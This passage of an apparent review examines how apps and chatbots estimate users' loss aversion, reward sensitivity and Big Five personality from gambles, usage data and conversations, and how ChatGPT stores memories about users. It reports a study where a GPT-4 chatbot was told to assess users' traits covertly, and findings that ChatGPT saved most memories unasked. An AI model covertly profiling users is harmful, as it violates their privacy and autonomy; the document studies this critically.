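The median loss aversion score was 1.88. The bank used this score to sort clients into four groups, called neutral (below 1), progressive (1 to 1.75), balanced (1.75 to 4) and careful (4 or more), and combined these with four levels of risk preference. Van Dolder and Vandenbroucke found that loss aversion and risk preference were largely independent. A cruder measure of loss aversion, which ignored how people distort probabilities, was strongly related to risk preference and only weakly related to the full measure. A shorter test using the cruder measure would therefore have confused loss aversion with risk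 preference, which the bank wanted to separate.

Clients saw their profile with a short description and could choose "Yes, that's me" or "Hmm, that's not me". Those who disagreed could choose a more cautious risk category but could not change their loss aversion category. The bank reported that 99.2% of clients accepted the profile, compared with 90% under the old procedure. This is weak evidence that the profiles were accurate, because most people will accept a reasonable-sounding description of themselves and the bank had also changed other parts of the procedure. But clients did at least know that the bank was measuring them and what it had concluded.

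The setting may have influenced the results. In an earlier Belgian pilot, which the bank presented as a game with no consequences, the median was only 1.20 among clients and 1.59 among employees. The samples and surrounding questions also differed, so the study cannot isolate the effect of presenting the test as a game. Designers who want to hide a personality test inside a game should still consider that the format may change people's answers.

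### The same choices can give different estimates

Two companies with identical records of Marta's choices may still disagree about her if they use different statistical methods. *Heterogeneity in Loss Aversion Estimates across Modeling Approaches* (Abburu, Agarwal and Mukherjee, 2025) applied four methods to 10 existing datasets with 686 people and more than 140,000 choices. In every dataset, people accepted or rejected 50-50 gambles with one gain and one loss.

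Two of the methods used the acceptance formula above. One searched for the λ and m that made a person's choices most probable, and the other used Bayes' rule, as in the worked example but with a continuous range of values. The third was logistic regression, a standard statistical technique that gives separate weights to gains and losses, whose ratio is λ. The fourth, the drift diffusion model, treats a decision as evidence that builds up until it reaches a threshold, and also uses the time the person took to decide.

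A dataset's median loss-aversion estimate (λ) did not differ significantly between methods, but individuals' estimates depended heavily on the method. The gap between a person's highest and lowest estimate averaged 0.76, and about 30% of people counted as loss averse by some methods but not by others.

The two methods based on the acceptance formula ranked people almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.995. Their correlation with logistic regression was about 0.69, and with the drift diffusion model only about 0.40. This last correlation is probably low partly because Abburu and colleagues fitted the drift diffusion model in a way that pulls each person's estimate towards the group average. The methods may also capture different things, since hesitating over a gamble is not the same as refusing it. An app should therefore store the method with each estimate, as well as the date and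 setting recommended in the previous section, because updating its statistical software could reclassify many of its users.

### Sensitivity to rewards

Gambles state their prizes in advance. Most rewards in an app don't work like that, because users discover what an activity is worth by trying it. Models of reinforcement learning, meaning learning by trial and error from rewards, describe this process. The simplest has one updating rule:

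Q ← Q + a(ρr − Q)

Q is how much reward a person expects from an option, and r is 1 if a reward arrives and 0 if it doesn't. The learning rate a, between 0 and 1, sets how far one experience shifts the expectation. Reward sensitivity is ρ, the value of the reward to that person. (It is unrelated to the exponent ρ in the previous section, although researchers use the same letter for both.) When choosing between options A and B, the person picks A with probability

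P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m(Q_A − Q_B)))

This is called a softmax rule, and m again stands for consistency.

Suppose Marta can pick one of two daily challenges, A or B. Her expectations for both start at zero, and her learning rate is 0.5. She tries A twice and gets a badge each time, so her expectation for A rises to 0.5ρ and then to 0.75ρ, while B stays at zero. The probability that she picks A next time is 0.82 if ρ is 4 and m is 0.5, and also if ρ is 1 and m is 2.

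Dividing the updating rule by ρ and writing q for Q/ρ gives q ← q + a(r − q), in which ρ no longer appears. The choice then depends on mρ(q_A − q_B), so only the product of m and ρ matters. A person who loves badges but chooses erratically is therefore indistinguishable from someone who likes them mildly and chooses consistently, and more data would not help. In *Mapping anhedonia onto reinforcement learning*, Huys, Pizzagalli and colleagues (2013) acknowledge this problem in their own estimates and warn that insensitivity to reward could look like a tendency to explore.

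The app may need only the product to predict Marta's next choice, but it needs more information to decide what to change. Better badges might help someone who finds the current ones dull, whereas someone who chooses erratically may just need a clearer screen.

Reward sensitivity (ρ) is also hard to separate from the learning rate (a). In principle, ρ determines where expectations end up and a determines how fast they get there. Huys and colleagues tried to separate the two using 392 sessions of a task in which people judged whether a cartoon mouth, shown for a tenth of a second, was long or short. Correct answers were rewarded 75% of the time for one length and only 30% of the time for the other. When people are unsure what they saw, they gradually come to favour the answer that was rewarded more often. Estimates of ρ and a had a correlation of −0.41, partly because a high value of one can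 make up for a low value of the other.

In this analysis, people who reported less pleasure in life had lower reward sensitivity (ρ), and reported pleasure was not linked to learning rate. This is some evidence that ρ reflects how people feel about rewards. But *Anhedonic Traits Do Not Impair Performance in a 3-Arm Bandit Task* reports that some studies have found a link between reported loss of pleasure and reward behaviour, while others have found none. Huys and colleagues also suggest that reward sensitivity and learning rate look more like states than traits, because people who had recovered from depression did not clearly differ from people who had never had it.

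### Do the estimates repeat?

Retesting gives a more direct answer. In *Reliability of Decision-Making and Reinforcement Learning Computational Parameters*, 50 people did two tasks and repeated them two weeks later. The tasks were the personally adjusted gambles from the previous section and a "four-armed bandit", a choice among four slot machines whose chances of winning and losing kept drifting.

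The researchers compared the two sessions using the intraclass correlation, which is 1 if each person gets the same score both times and close to 0 if different people's scores vary no more than one person's two scores. It was 0.68 for loss aversion, 0.60 for the learning rate from rewards and 0.52 for reward sensitivity. A joint statistical model of both sessions, which accounts for the uncertainty in each person's estimate, raised the correlation to 0.87 for loss aversion and 0.68 for reward sensitivity.

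The study also checked whether estimates from the first session could predict choices in the second. For the gambles, a person's own estimates predicted 68% of choices, compared with 50% for guessing, and did better than the group's average values. For the slot machines, a person's own estimates predicted 42% of choices, compared with 25% for guessing, but were not detectably better than the group average. The slot-machine result is discouraging for anyone who wants to tailor rewards, because knowing individual differences added little to knowing how people in general behave, even though those differences were somewhat repeatable.

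Games may be less reliable still. In *Reliability of gamified reinforcement learning in densely sampled longitudinal assessments*, people played a learning game many times. The intraclass correlation was 0.34 for reward sensitivity, 0.23 for the learning rate from wins, and 0.53 for the learning rate from losses. People's scores in each round barely distinguished one person from another (0.10).

Practice is one reason these estimates are unreliable. In an experiment from *Improving the Reliability of the Pavlovian Go/No-Go Task for Computational Psychiatry Research*, estimated sensitivity to rewards and punishments nearly tripled between the first session and another three days later, then levelled off. Personality doesn't change that much in three days, so people had probably learned how the task worked and begun to choose more consistently. The model cannot distinguish this from caring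 more about the outcome. Developers would be wise to ignore data from a new user's first few days, although that is when they most want to personalise the app.

### From tests to everyday traces

Most companies will never ask their users to accept or reject gambles, so they have to work from clicks, purchases, game histories and responses to reminders. These records are plentiful but lack much of the information the formulas require. A purchase record shows what Marta bought and what she paid, but seldom what else she considered or what she would have regarded as a loss. If she buys on the last day of a sale, it may be because she hates missing a bargain or because she was paid that morning.

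Reminders come closest to a proper test because the app controls their wording and timing. It can randomly choose a loss frame or a gain frame each day, which avoids the problem that streak messages reach only people who have a streak. But the data build up slowly. If Marta's true open rates were 30% for loss-framed messages and 20% for gain-framed ones, a large difference for app notifications, the app would need about 150 messages of each kind before a gap of that size was twice its standard error, the usual threshold for ruling out chance. At one message a day, that takes about ten months, and her habits may have changed by then.

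A company can get around this by measuring the trait properly in a small group of users and predicting it for everyone else. It recruits perhaps a thousand users to fill in a questionnaire or choose between gambles that adapt to their earlier choices. It then trains a model to predict their scores from the ordinary data it already holds about them. After checking the model on test-takers it left out of the training, the company applies it to the users who never took the test. The Facebook Likes study used this method, as did the fashion retailer's experiment described in "Do messages matched to loss aversion or reward sensitivity work?"

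The accuracy of the second step is limited by how reliably the first step measures the trait. Chapman and colleagues found that scores from two sittings of the gambles six months apart correlated at 0.38. At that level of reliability, a model that detects only the lasting part of the trait can be expected to correlate with the scores from one sitting at no more than about 0.62 (the square root of 0.38). Real models will fall well below that. The volunteers may also differ from the users who ignored the invitation, and the relationship between shopping and loss aversion may shift when the shop changes its prices.

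A model that accurately predicts loss aversion from purchases could still be detecting little more than whether someone went to university. In Chapman and colleagues' surveys, cognitive ability was the strongest correlate of loss aversion, with higher scorers more loss averse. Van Dolder and Vandenbroucke found a similar link with education among bank clients. Before paying for such a model, a company should check that it predicts loss aversion better than age, sex and education alone.

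### Descriptions without named traits

Some researchers replace named traits with a list of numbers for each person, called a learned representation. A neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, produces the list, which helps predict that person's choices. Two people with similar lists tend to choose alike, but no single number corresponds to a trait such as loss aversion.

In *Learning to Represent Individual Differences for Choice Decision Making*, Chen, Weng and colleagues (2022) modelled the decisions of 1,205 people who had each made 64 choices between gambles. They trained their models on 80% of the choices and tested them on the rest. A network given only the gambles predicted 70.1% of choices correctly. Adding 200 learned numbers for each person raised accuracy to 73.4%. Replacing those numbers with a few words each person had typed about topics that interested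 them, such as "politics" or "video games", raised it to 75.7%. A conventional model, with four parameters per person for attitudes to risk and to other people's winnings, predicted 74.9% correctly.

Chen and colleagues split the choices rather than the people between training and testing, so the same person could appear in both. A distinctive set of hobbies could then have partly served to identify someone, letting the network base its predictions on that person's choices in the training data. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a dozen words about someone's hobbies reveal how they gamble. A fairer test for an app would use people who were not in the training data.

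The learned representation's advantage over the conventional model was under one percentage point overall and a little over two points for gambles with losses. But a company that uses it can no longer give users an explanation they can question. If Marta asks why she keeps getting streak messages, the company can only point to a list of 200 unnamed numbers, instead of telling her that her estimated λ is 2.1. Learned representations make more sense where no good theory exists, since the conventional model works only for the kind of gamble economists designed it for.

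### Guessing risk preference from a description

LLMs can also guess a trait from a paragraph about the person, without data on any choices. *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* (Liu, Yang and Tam, 2025) tested two small models, Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B, on 400 invented people, each with a short biography covering details such as job, hobbies and politics.

When asked to label each person's attitude to risk, Llama called 94.5% of the women and 24.5% of the men risk averse. OLMo's figures were 90% and 16%. Liu and colleagues consider this reasonable because earlier research also finds women more cautious on average. But the real average difference is modest, and the models seem to have treated it as a rule. Because the people are invented, there is also no way to check whether any individual label is right.

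In a harder test, the models had to choose between gambles and sure amounts as each person would. The researchers then fitted the parameters of prospect theory to the answers. The average λ, which measures loss aversion, was 0.52 for men and 0.49 for women with Llama, and 1.03 and 1.04 with OLMo, so it depended far more on the model than on the person's sex. Liu and colleagues count the lack of a difference between men and women as a failure, but it may not be one, because among the bank clients, risk aversion was related to sex and age, but loss aversion was related only to education.

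As a remedy, they also propose training the models to give answers that fit each person's risk preference. But the training labels come from the same simple question that produced the lopsided results for men and women, so a model trained this way may become more consistent without learning anything about real people. Newer and larger models may do better at the original task, but showing this would require a test with real users making real choices.

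### What people say and what they do

Users may also say directly what they plan to do. If Marta tells her coaching app "I'll go for a run tonight", the app has to decide how much weight to give that against her record of the past month. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Words or Deeds?*, studied the same problem in a game. Forty-two students at a Chinese university each played five games of six rounds against chatbots. In every round, the student and the chatbot could talk before each decided whether to cooperate. If both cooperated, they got 2 points each. If only one cooperated, that player got nothing and the other got 3. If neither cooperated, neither scored.

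Eight LLMs that had not taken part then predicted the students' decisions from the records. Zhang and colleagues scored them by how often the models rated a randomly chosen cooperative decision as more likely to be cooperative than a randomly chosen betrayal, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Past decisions alone gave 0.80 and dialogue alone gave 0.70. Combining them gave 0.79, so adding dialogue to past decisions produced no detectable improvement.

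The averages hide two large effects that cancel out. These are the shares of correct predictions in rounds where the student had announced a decision:

| Rounds | Past decisions in the game | With the round's dialogue added |
|---|---|---|
| All with an announcement | 73% | 74% |
| Student kept their word | 76% | 95% |
| Student broke their word | 65% | 17% |

The models mostly predicted that students would do what they announced, so their predictions were nearly perfect when students were honest and much worse than chance when they weren't. Nearly all announcements (96%) promised cooperation, and students broke more than a quarter of those promises. When the researchers inserted a made-up sentence announcing a decision into rounds where the student had announced none, accuracy rose from 75% to 98% if the sentence matched the student's real decision and fell to 8% if it didn't.

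Ignoring statements would also be a mistake. Students sometimes announced a move they had not yet made in that game. The models estimated a 13% chance that they would follow through when given only past decisions, and 69% when also given the dialogue. The students followed through 40% of the time, although this figure comes from only 53 rounds played by 20 people.

Zhang and colleagues fixed this by giving the models a list of what the student had said and then done in each earlier round. For those surprising announcements, the average prediction fell from 69% to 40%, which matched the students' behaviour. An exercise app could keep the same kind of list, pairing Marta's promises to run with her step counts.

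Marta's promises may deserve more trust than the students' did, because the students could profit from misleading their opponent, while she gains nothing by lying to an exercise app. She may well overestimate her own willpower, though. The study was also small, with low stakes, and the researchers had switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning.

The researchers also instructed each chatbot to show one of the Big Five traits strongly. Students cooperated with the agreeable chatbot in 71% of rounds and with the extraverted one in 55%, but the models predicted 65% and 63%. The models also largely missed that students cooperated somewhat more with a chatbot whose main trait they shared. Giving the models the students' Big Five scores corrected only about a quarter of that error. The list of promises and outcomes had shown directly how each student's words related to their actions, whereas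 with a personality score the models had to infer what an agreeable person would do next.

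## Inferring personality from conversations

If Marta chats with her app's built-in coach, an LLM can estimate her Big Five scores from what she types, without a questionnaire. Researchers have tried this with Facebook posts, interviews, diaries and donated ChatGPT histories. In some tests the estimates were no better than guesses, while in others they correlated with questionnaire scores at 0.5 or more.

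### From text to trait scores

The simplest method is to ask an LLM to score the person's traits. The prompt contains the person's words and requests five trait scores in a fixed format that software can read and store. In *Benchmarking Personality Inference in Large Language Models Using Real-World Conversations*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) asked for a rating of each trait from 1 to 5. In some runs they also told the model to reason in writing first, by summarising the tone of the text, picking out revealing phrases and justifying its scores.

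Piastra and Catellani (2025), in *On the emergent capabilities of ChatGPT 4 to estimate personality traits*, told the model to act as a social psychologist and, in some versions, to state its confidence in each score. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2025), in *Mind Reading or Misreading?*, review this experiment and report that the confidence figures were unreliable and that asking for them made the trait scores worse. An app therefore can't rely on them to filter out doubtful estimates, and developers have to work out the margin of error themselves by comparing estimates with questionnaire results.

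Another method is to have the LLM fill in a questionnaire on the person's behalf. The ten-statement BFI-10 has two statements about conscientiousness, "does a thorough job" and "tends to be lazy". Suppose the LLM predicts from Marta's chats that she would give herself 4 out of 5 for thoroughness and 2 for laziness. The software reverses the laziness rating (6 − 2 = 4) and averages the two, which gives her a 4 for conscientiousness. In *Investigating Large Language Models in Inferring Personality Traits from User Conversations*, Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025) found that, with GPT-4o, this worked better than direct scoring, perhaps because a chat is more likely to contain evidence of laziness than of something as abstract as conscientiousness.

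A company that has questionnaire scores for some of its users can also train a model to predict those scores from their chats, then apply it to everyone else, as with Facebook Likes. It might fine-tune a language model, which means training it further on these users' chats and scores. Or it might turn each person's text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the content, and fit an equation that predicts trait scores from those numbers.

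None of these methods will work if the text contains little about the person. A chatbot can fix that by steering the conversation. For *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, Matšenas, Lello and colleagues (2026) wrote 20 opening questions, four for each trait. For conscientiousness, the chatbot might ask about something important the person had to get done that week and how it went. For extraversion, it might ask whether they would rather be alone or call a friend after an exhausting day. The chatbot asked follow-up questions until it had enough information or the person had sent ten messages. A separate LLM then read all 20 conversations and scored the traits.

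### A chatbot that probes without telling the user

Early tests of LLMs used text that people had written for other reasons. *Large language models can infer psychological dispositions of social media users* (Peters and Matz, 2024; first released in 2023) used the latest 200 status updates from each of 1,000 Facebook users, about 3,400 words per person. GPT models rated each user's personality from these updates without any training on these users. The ratings correlated with the users' scores on a 100-item questionnaire at 0.29 on average, which is lower than most results from Likes.

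A 2024 experiment by Peters and colleagues showed that a chatbot's ability to infer personality depends heavily on what it asks. The researchers had 566 people each exchange 15 messages with one of three versions of a GPT-4 chatbot, without telling them what the study was about. GPT-4 then scored each transcript three times, and the researchers averaged the scores.

| What the model instruction told the chatbot to do | Average correlation | Range across the five traits | Correct side of the average, per 100 people |
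|---|---|---|---|
| Assess the user's traits without revealing it | 0.443 | 0.245 to 0.640 | 65 |
| Get to know the user | 0.218 | 0.066 to 0.373 | 57 |
| Be a helpful assistant | 0.117 | −0.004 to 0.209 | 54 |

The researchers also told half the users to chat as if they had just met someone, and the other half to use the chatbot however they liked. The instructions made no detectable difference to accuracy, so the chatbot's behaviour mattered much more than what users set out to do.

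Users did not seem to mind the probing. They found the assessing chatbot about as natural, pleasant and engaging as the one that was only getting to know them, and rated the plain assistant lower. Peters and colleagues conclude that developers can seek personality-related information without worrying about alienating users. The finding also means that users can't rely on a conversation feeling odd when a chatbot is assessing them. But the participants were paid to have a "meaningful exchange" with a chatbot, and someone who only wants help with a spreadsheet might be less patient with questions about their weekend.

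### What these correlations mean for one user

The last column of the table uses the formula from the first section. Even the probing chatbot would put 35 of every 100 users on the wrong side of the average.

Most of the uncertainty about any one person also remains after the estimate. Before the chat, the spread of plausible scores for Marta is as wide as the spread of scores across people. Afterwards, it shrinks to √(1 − r²) of that width, where r is the correlation. A correlation of 0.443 makes it about 10% narrower, and one of 0.218 only about 2% narrower.

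Designers can make fewer mistakes by acting only on extreme estimates. Suppose the probing chatbot's estimate of Marta's extraversion is higher than for 90% of users. She then has about a 74% chance of really being above average, but only a 21% chance of really being in the top tenth. With the weaker correlation of 0.218, the chance that she is above average falls to 61%. An app that acted only on extreme estimates would send most users the standard message.

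### Consistent but inaccurate scores from interviews

The 2025 study by Zhu and colleagues used longer and more personal material. Interviewers asked 555 American adults about the previous day, a difficulty in their lives, how they were coping with it, and a recent good event and a recent bad one. The group included firefighters, people with multiple sclerosis, people recovering from injury or trauma, and first-year students. The 518 who had complete BFI-10 scores spoke about 3,000 words on average.

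Four LLMs scored the transcripts, and no trait reached a correlation of 0.30. The highest correlation was 0.25, for conscientiousness with GPT-4.1 mini. A correlation of that size would put about 58 in 100 people on the correct side of the average. For extraversion, the correlations ranged from −0.11 to 0.04. Reasoning before scoring did not reliably help.

The scores were nevertheless very consistent. When the researchers scored 50 transcripts three times with GPT-4.1 mini, the intraclass correlations were between 0.81 and 1.00. Scores from different models also agreed fairly well (0.54 to 0.76) when the models scored the traits directly. A developer who checked only repeatability would have concluded that the method worked.

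One transcript suggests why the models could agree and still be wrong. A student described a week of sorority recruitment, full of parties, dinners and new friends. GPT-5 mini gave her 4.5 out of 5 for extraversion, but she had given herself 2.0. *Supplementary Analyses and Materials for Benchmarking Personality Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that the model scored her this high even though its output mentioned that recruitment week had strongly shaped her behaviour. Zhu and colleagues think LLMs often mistake passing states for traits in this way. Different models can make the same mistake when they read about the same unusual week.

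The way the researchers prepared the text could also be an explanation. They removed punctuation and the words on a standard list of common English words, which includes "not". However, when they later gave GPT-5 mini the transcripts in conversational form, with the interviewers' questions included, the highest correlation was only 0.16.

### Better results after training, and reasons for doubt

That later test comes from Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*. They also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini on data from 80% of the 518 people and tested it on the rest, about 104. The correlations in two training runs were 0.69 and 0.72 for conscientiousness, 0.63 in both for agreeableness, and about 0.4 for neuroticism. The correlation for extraversion was 0.17 in one run and 0.39 in the other, and for openness it was slightly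 below zero in both.

A correlation of 0.72 would put about 76 people in 100 on the correct side of the average, far more than the other methods would. But a year earlier, the same team's *Evaluating LLM Alignment on Personality Inference from Real-World Interview Data* (2025) found no correlation above 0.26 on real interviews, even after fine-tuning smaller models.

One possible explanation is the sample, which combines five earlier studies. A transcript usually makes clear which study it came from, because firefighters talk about fires and students about classes. If average scores differed between the five groups, a model could do well by identifying the group and predicting its average, without learning anything about individuals. The two traits that the fine-tuned model predicted best, conscientiousness and agreeableness, also had average scores (2.74 and 2.63) below the midpoint of the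 scale, although people usually rate themselves well above it. The groups may have been unusual, or the studies may have recorded answers differently.

More training data did not help either. With one of the embedding methods, the average correlation was 0.31 after training on 82 people and 0.27 after training on all 414. Zhu and colleagues suggest that they may not have tuned this method well enough. But we would also expect this result if the model were learning differences between groups, since a few dozen examples are enough for that. Testing the fine-tuned model within each group would show whether it can distinguish between people in the same group, such as two firefighters.

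*Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (Chawota, Speer and colleagues, 2026) provides separate evidence on fine-tuning. In a large sample of written answers to open-ended questions, fine-tuned models agreed best with people's questionnaire scores, and LLMs without fine-tuning agreed least. Fine-tuning therefore likely improves the estimates, but 0.72 is probably too optimistic for a new group of users.

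### What ChatGPT histories reveal

Companies that run chatbots already have large collections of everyday conversations. *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?* (Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey, 2026) is the closest test of what these conversations reveal about personality. The researchers collected 62,090 chats from 668 ChatGPT users in the United States and Britain, who also took a personality test. They sorted the chats by topic and fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small language model often used to classify text, to place each person in one of three classes for each trait.

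The models did better than chance for some combinations of trait and topic. Chats about relationships and personal reflection revealed the most about extraversion, with a relative improvement of 44% over the baseline accuracy. If the baseline was one in three, accuracy rose to 48%, so the model still misclassified more than half of people.

The highest accuracy Desmarais reports is 61%. If the three classes were equally large, a random guess would be right 33% of the time, and 61% would be surprisingly high. Assuming normal distributions, it would require a correlation of about 0.75, compared with 0.12 for the ordinary assistant in the experiment by Peters and colleagues.

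The classes were more likely unequal, which makes guessing easier. Di Cursi and colleagues used 14,221 Reddit posts, of which only 2,512 were labelled as showing high conscientiousness. A program that always answered "no" would be right for 82% of these posts. "Up to" also means that 61% was the best of many results, and the best result is usually partly due to luck.

News reports disagree about which traits were easiest to detect. Desmarais names agreeableness and emotional stability, and says the models struggled with conscientiousness. RBC-Ukraine's *Your ChatGPT conversations may expose your personality, researchers warn* (2026) names extraversion and neuroticism, and adds that chats about religion revealed conscientiousness. Both can be partly right, because a trait that is hard to detect overall may be easier to detect in chats about one topic. Both reports also say that longer histories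 gave more accurate results, which favours chatbots with stored memories. However, people who donate their chats may have less private histories than people who refuse.

### Why results differ so much

According to *From direct scoring to cue integration*, the accuracy of personality estimates depends on the source text, the measure they are compared with, how visible the trait is, and how the method represents the text. The source text seems to matter most. When Peters and colleagues kept the model and questionnaire the same and changed only what the chatbot said, the average correlation nearly quadrupled.

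The guided conversations by Matšenas and colleagues also produced fairly high correlations, from 0.38 for agreeableness to 0.58 for extraversion, using Gemini 2.5 Flash. But only 33 people completed the study, so the 95% interval for agreeableness runs from about 0.04 to 0.64. Participants filled in the questionnaire after the 20 chats, so they may have answered it in line with what they had just told the chatbot about their week, which would inflate the correlations. They rated the chatbot's profile about as accurate as the questionnaire's (4 out of 5 for each), but this is weak evidence, for the same reason that bank clients' acceptance of their profiles was.

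Chawota and colleagues investigated why targeted questions help. They found that questions they wrote for a particular trait drew out more material relevant to that trait than generic questions did, which brought estimates closer to people's questionnaire scores. By contrast, Li (2026), in *The Effect of Prompt Construct Relevance*, found that when 133 people talked to a chatbot about what work interested them, their answers revealed personality about as well as answers to questions about personality.

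These findings are compatible if inferring personality depends on whether people describe what they like and do, whatever the official topic. For example, someone who explains why she would hate to work alone has said something about her extraversion. If this explanation is right, a careers chatbot could collect personality data without asking any questions that look personal.

Longer text also makes inferences more accurate, up to a point. When Zhu and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 mini only the first 100 words of each interview, most correlations were below 0.06. With 1,000 words, the best were about 0.2, and the full transcripts did no better. *Automating Personality-Based Employment Interviews* reports that short answers with little context also limited accuracy in job interviews with a chatbot.

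Some situations reveal little about personality to either LLMs or people. *From Tasks to Traits* (2026) used recordings of 363 people in brief online group discussions designed to resemble a hiring exercise. Gemini 2.0 Flash's estimates of their traits correlated with their test scores at only 0.07 to 0.20, but for most traits the correlation was higher than for trained human raters. An LLM's estimates can match questionnaire scores poorly and still be as accurate as those of a person with the same information.

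Personal diaries seem to contain more information about personality. In *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026) had seven commercial LLMs, without any special training, score personality from daily video diaries and recordings of people saying whatever came to mind. The models' scores agreed with people's self-ratings about as well as ratings by friends and family typically do, and the average across the seven models agreed best. The scores also predicted daily behaviour and mental health.

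The University of Michigan's press release, *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell*, goes further and says that AI can judge people at least as accurately as those closest to them. But it also says that the study, which had just over 160 participants, did not test this. The comparison uses figures from other research, in which friends and relatives judged people who were not in this study.

Which trait is easiest to estimate depends on the kind of text. Extraversion was the easiest in the guided conversations and nearly impossible to estimate in the interviews. Openness was among the easiest in Facebook posts and group discussions, but even the fine-tuned model could not predict it from interviews. Developers therefore can't assume that a trait they estimated well in one kind of conversation will be as easy to estimate in another.

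Noise in the questionnaire explains only part of the weak correlations. In the interview sample, the reliability of the BFI-10 ranged from 0.43 for openness to 0.69 for conscientiousness. By the square-root rule from the previous section, even a perfect estimate of the underlying trait would correlate with these scores at only about 0.65 and 0.83, respectively. Correcting for this noise would raise the correlation for conscientiousness only from 0.25 to 0.30, and correlations near zero would remain weak.

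### Models' bias towards certain scores

LLMs also tend to give some scores too often. In the 2025 interview study of 518 people, they rated nearly 300 more people as highly agreeable or conscientious than had rated themselves that way. GPT-4.1 mini's typical error (root mean square) for agreeableness was 1.71 points on the five-point scale. Giving everyone the sample average would have reduced it to 1.13.

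The direction of the bias is hard to predict. In the chats run by Peters and colleagues, GPT-4 tended to score users too low on every trait. Di Cursi and colleagues asked GPT-4 and four smaller models whether each trait was present in a text. Adding detailed trait descriptions to the prompt reduced invalid answers but led the models to label traits as present too often. No combination of model and prompt was reliable across all three collections of text.

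If an LLM rates everyone one point too high, the correlation and the ranking of users stay the same. But the error matters when an app uses a fixed cutoff, such as a gentler tone for anyone who scores above 4 for neuroticism. The company can correct the bias by giving a sample of users a questionnaire and adjusting the scale, but it would have to repeat this whenever it switched models or reworded the instruction. Averaging the ratings of several models, as Wright and colleagues did, cancels out errors specific to one model but not those the models share.

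Errors that affect some groups more than others are harder to fix. Peters and colleagues found only small differences in accuracy by age, sex, race, education and income, though they call this analysis preliminary. *From Tasks to Traits* reports that selecting job candidates by its LLM scores would have put one sex at a disadvantage. The scores also did not separate the traits well enough, and the paper concludes that the scores were not good enough to use on their own in hiring.

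### Would newer models do better?

Most of these tests used models that have since been replaced. The probing experiment used a June 2023 version of GPT-4. The newest model named in the interview studies was GPT-5 mini, a small model from August 2025. In the 2025 interview study, its best correlation was 0.20, compared with 0.25 for the older GPT-4.1 mini, so newer models don't necessarily infer personality more accurately.

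Some evidence from 2026 suggests that LLMs can do well without training when the text is good. Besides the diary study by Wright and colleagues, *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries* reports an average correlation of 0.42 between LLM ratings and self-reports of mental health problems. Ratings by people who know the person well usually correlate with self-reports at 0.43 to 0.45. The LLM ratings were of symptoms rather than Big Five traits, and people may mention symptoms more openly.

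A more capable model still can't find information that isn't in the text. If Marta asks her coach only how to stretch a calf muscle, her question may reveal almost nothing about her personality. Newer models are more likely to improve the estimates by asking better questions. Testing this would require new experiments with live conversations, because re-scoring old transcripts would miss the improvement.

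### From personality to rewards and losses

None of these studies measured reward sensitivity or loss aversion. An app could try to estimate them from personality traits, since people with high BAS scores tend to be more extraverted, and people with high BIS scores more neurotic. But each step loses accuracy. Suppose extraversion and reward sensitivity correlate at 0.4, a figure chosen only for illustration, and a probing chatbot's estimates correlate with extraversion at 0.44. If the chat reveals nothing else about reward sensitivity, the estimates would correlate with it at about 0.18 (0.4 × 0.44). They would correctly place about 56 in 100 people above or below average.

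Loss aversion is harder to infer. Results from questionnaires and gambling tasks barely agree, so an LLM that correctly predicted what Marta would say about risk might still be wrong about which gambles she would refuse. A model trained on chats might also mostly detect how educated someone sounds, a risk it shares with models trained on purchases. In the group discussions, intelligence was one of the easiest characteristics for the LLM to estimate (0.20).

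To test the idea properly, researchers would need people who both donate their chats and choose between real gambles. A chatbot that can steer a conversation can instead ask Marta questions such as whether she would take a coin toss that pays $15 or costs $10. It can then estimate λ from her answers without inferring her personality.

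## What chatbots store about a user and how it changes their replies

A general-purpose chatbot can respond differently to different users without estimating their personality traits, as long as it has notes about each user and a way to bring them into the next conversation. Much of the research on such notes concerns ChatGPT, because its users could download their chat histories and donate them to researchers.

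### From chat to profile to reply

Suppose Marta types, "Can you fit in a 20-minute run before work? I can't stand losing my streak." The software first *extracts* a fact she stated (she wants to run before work) or an inference (she hates losing progress). It *stores* the result, usually as a short sentence. When she asks for help with a savings plan a week later, the software *retrieves* the notes that seem relevant and *inserts* them into the prompt along with her question. The model itself hasn't changed, but its input now includes "User hates losing progress", so it may steer her away from shares because of what she said about running.

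The version of ChatGPT that researchers have studied most used a component called the bio tool to store notes about users. The model sent the tool a sentence about the user, and the tool logged a confirmation, which researchers later used to find the entries. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the chatbot can now draw on other sources besides saved notes, including past chats, files, connected apps such as Gmail, and user-written custom instructions. It searches them only when the extra context is likely to help. It may also use what it remembers to word a web search, for example by adding a dietary preference when the user is looking for a restaurant.

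### What 2,050 memories contained

For *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), Dash, Wu and colleagues obtained the ChatGPT histories of 80 people, mostly in Europe and the United States. They found 2,050 memory entries from 65 of these people.

Only 84 of the saved entries (4%) followed a message containing a phrase such as "remember" or "note that", so ChatGPT apparently saved the other 96% without being asked. A keyword search can miss requests in unusual wording, but *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026), a larger audit that allowed for typos and several languages, found that ChatGPT had saved 95% of entries without a request. That audit covered 7,051 entries from 766 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan.

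Dash and colleagues had GPT-4o label the contents, and it marked 52% of the entries as containing psychological information. This information need not be intimate. The labels come from research on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people think and feel, and one of them, "desires", includes ordinary preferences and goals. A note that someone wants more energy and plans to change his diet would count. Desires appeared in 73% of the psychological entries, emotions in 14% and beliefs in 11%.

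Most of these entries therefore fall between traits and states. Dash and colleagues class them as characteristic adaptations, personality psychologists' term for the particular goals and plans through which someone's character shows itself. A few come close to a motivational trait, such as the entry that a user "has a fear of failure, particularly related to making major career decisions". A psychologist might expect this person to have a high BIS score. But ChatGPT stored only a sentence, with no score or margin of error, and a later reader can't tell from it whether it is based on one bad evening or fifty conversations.

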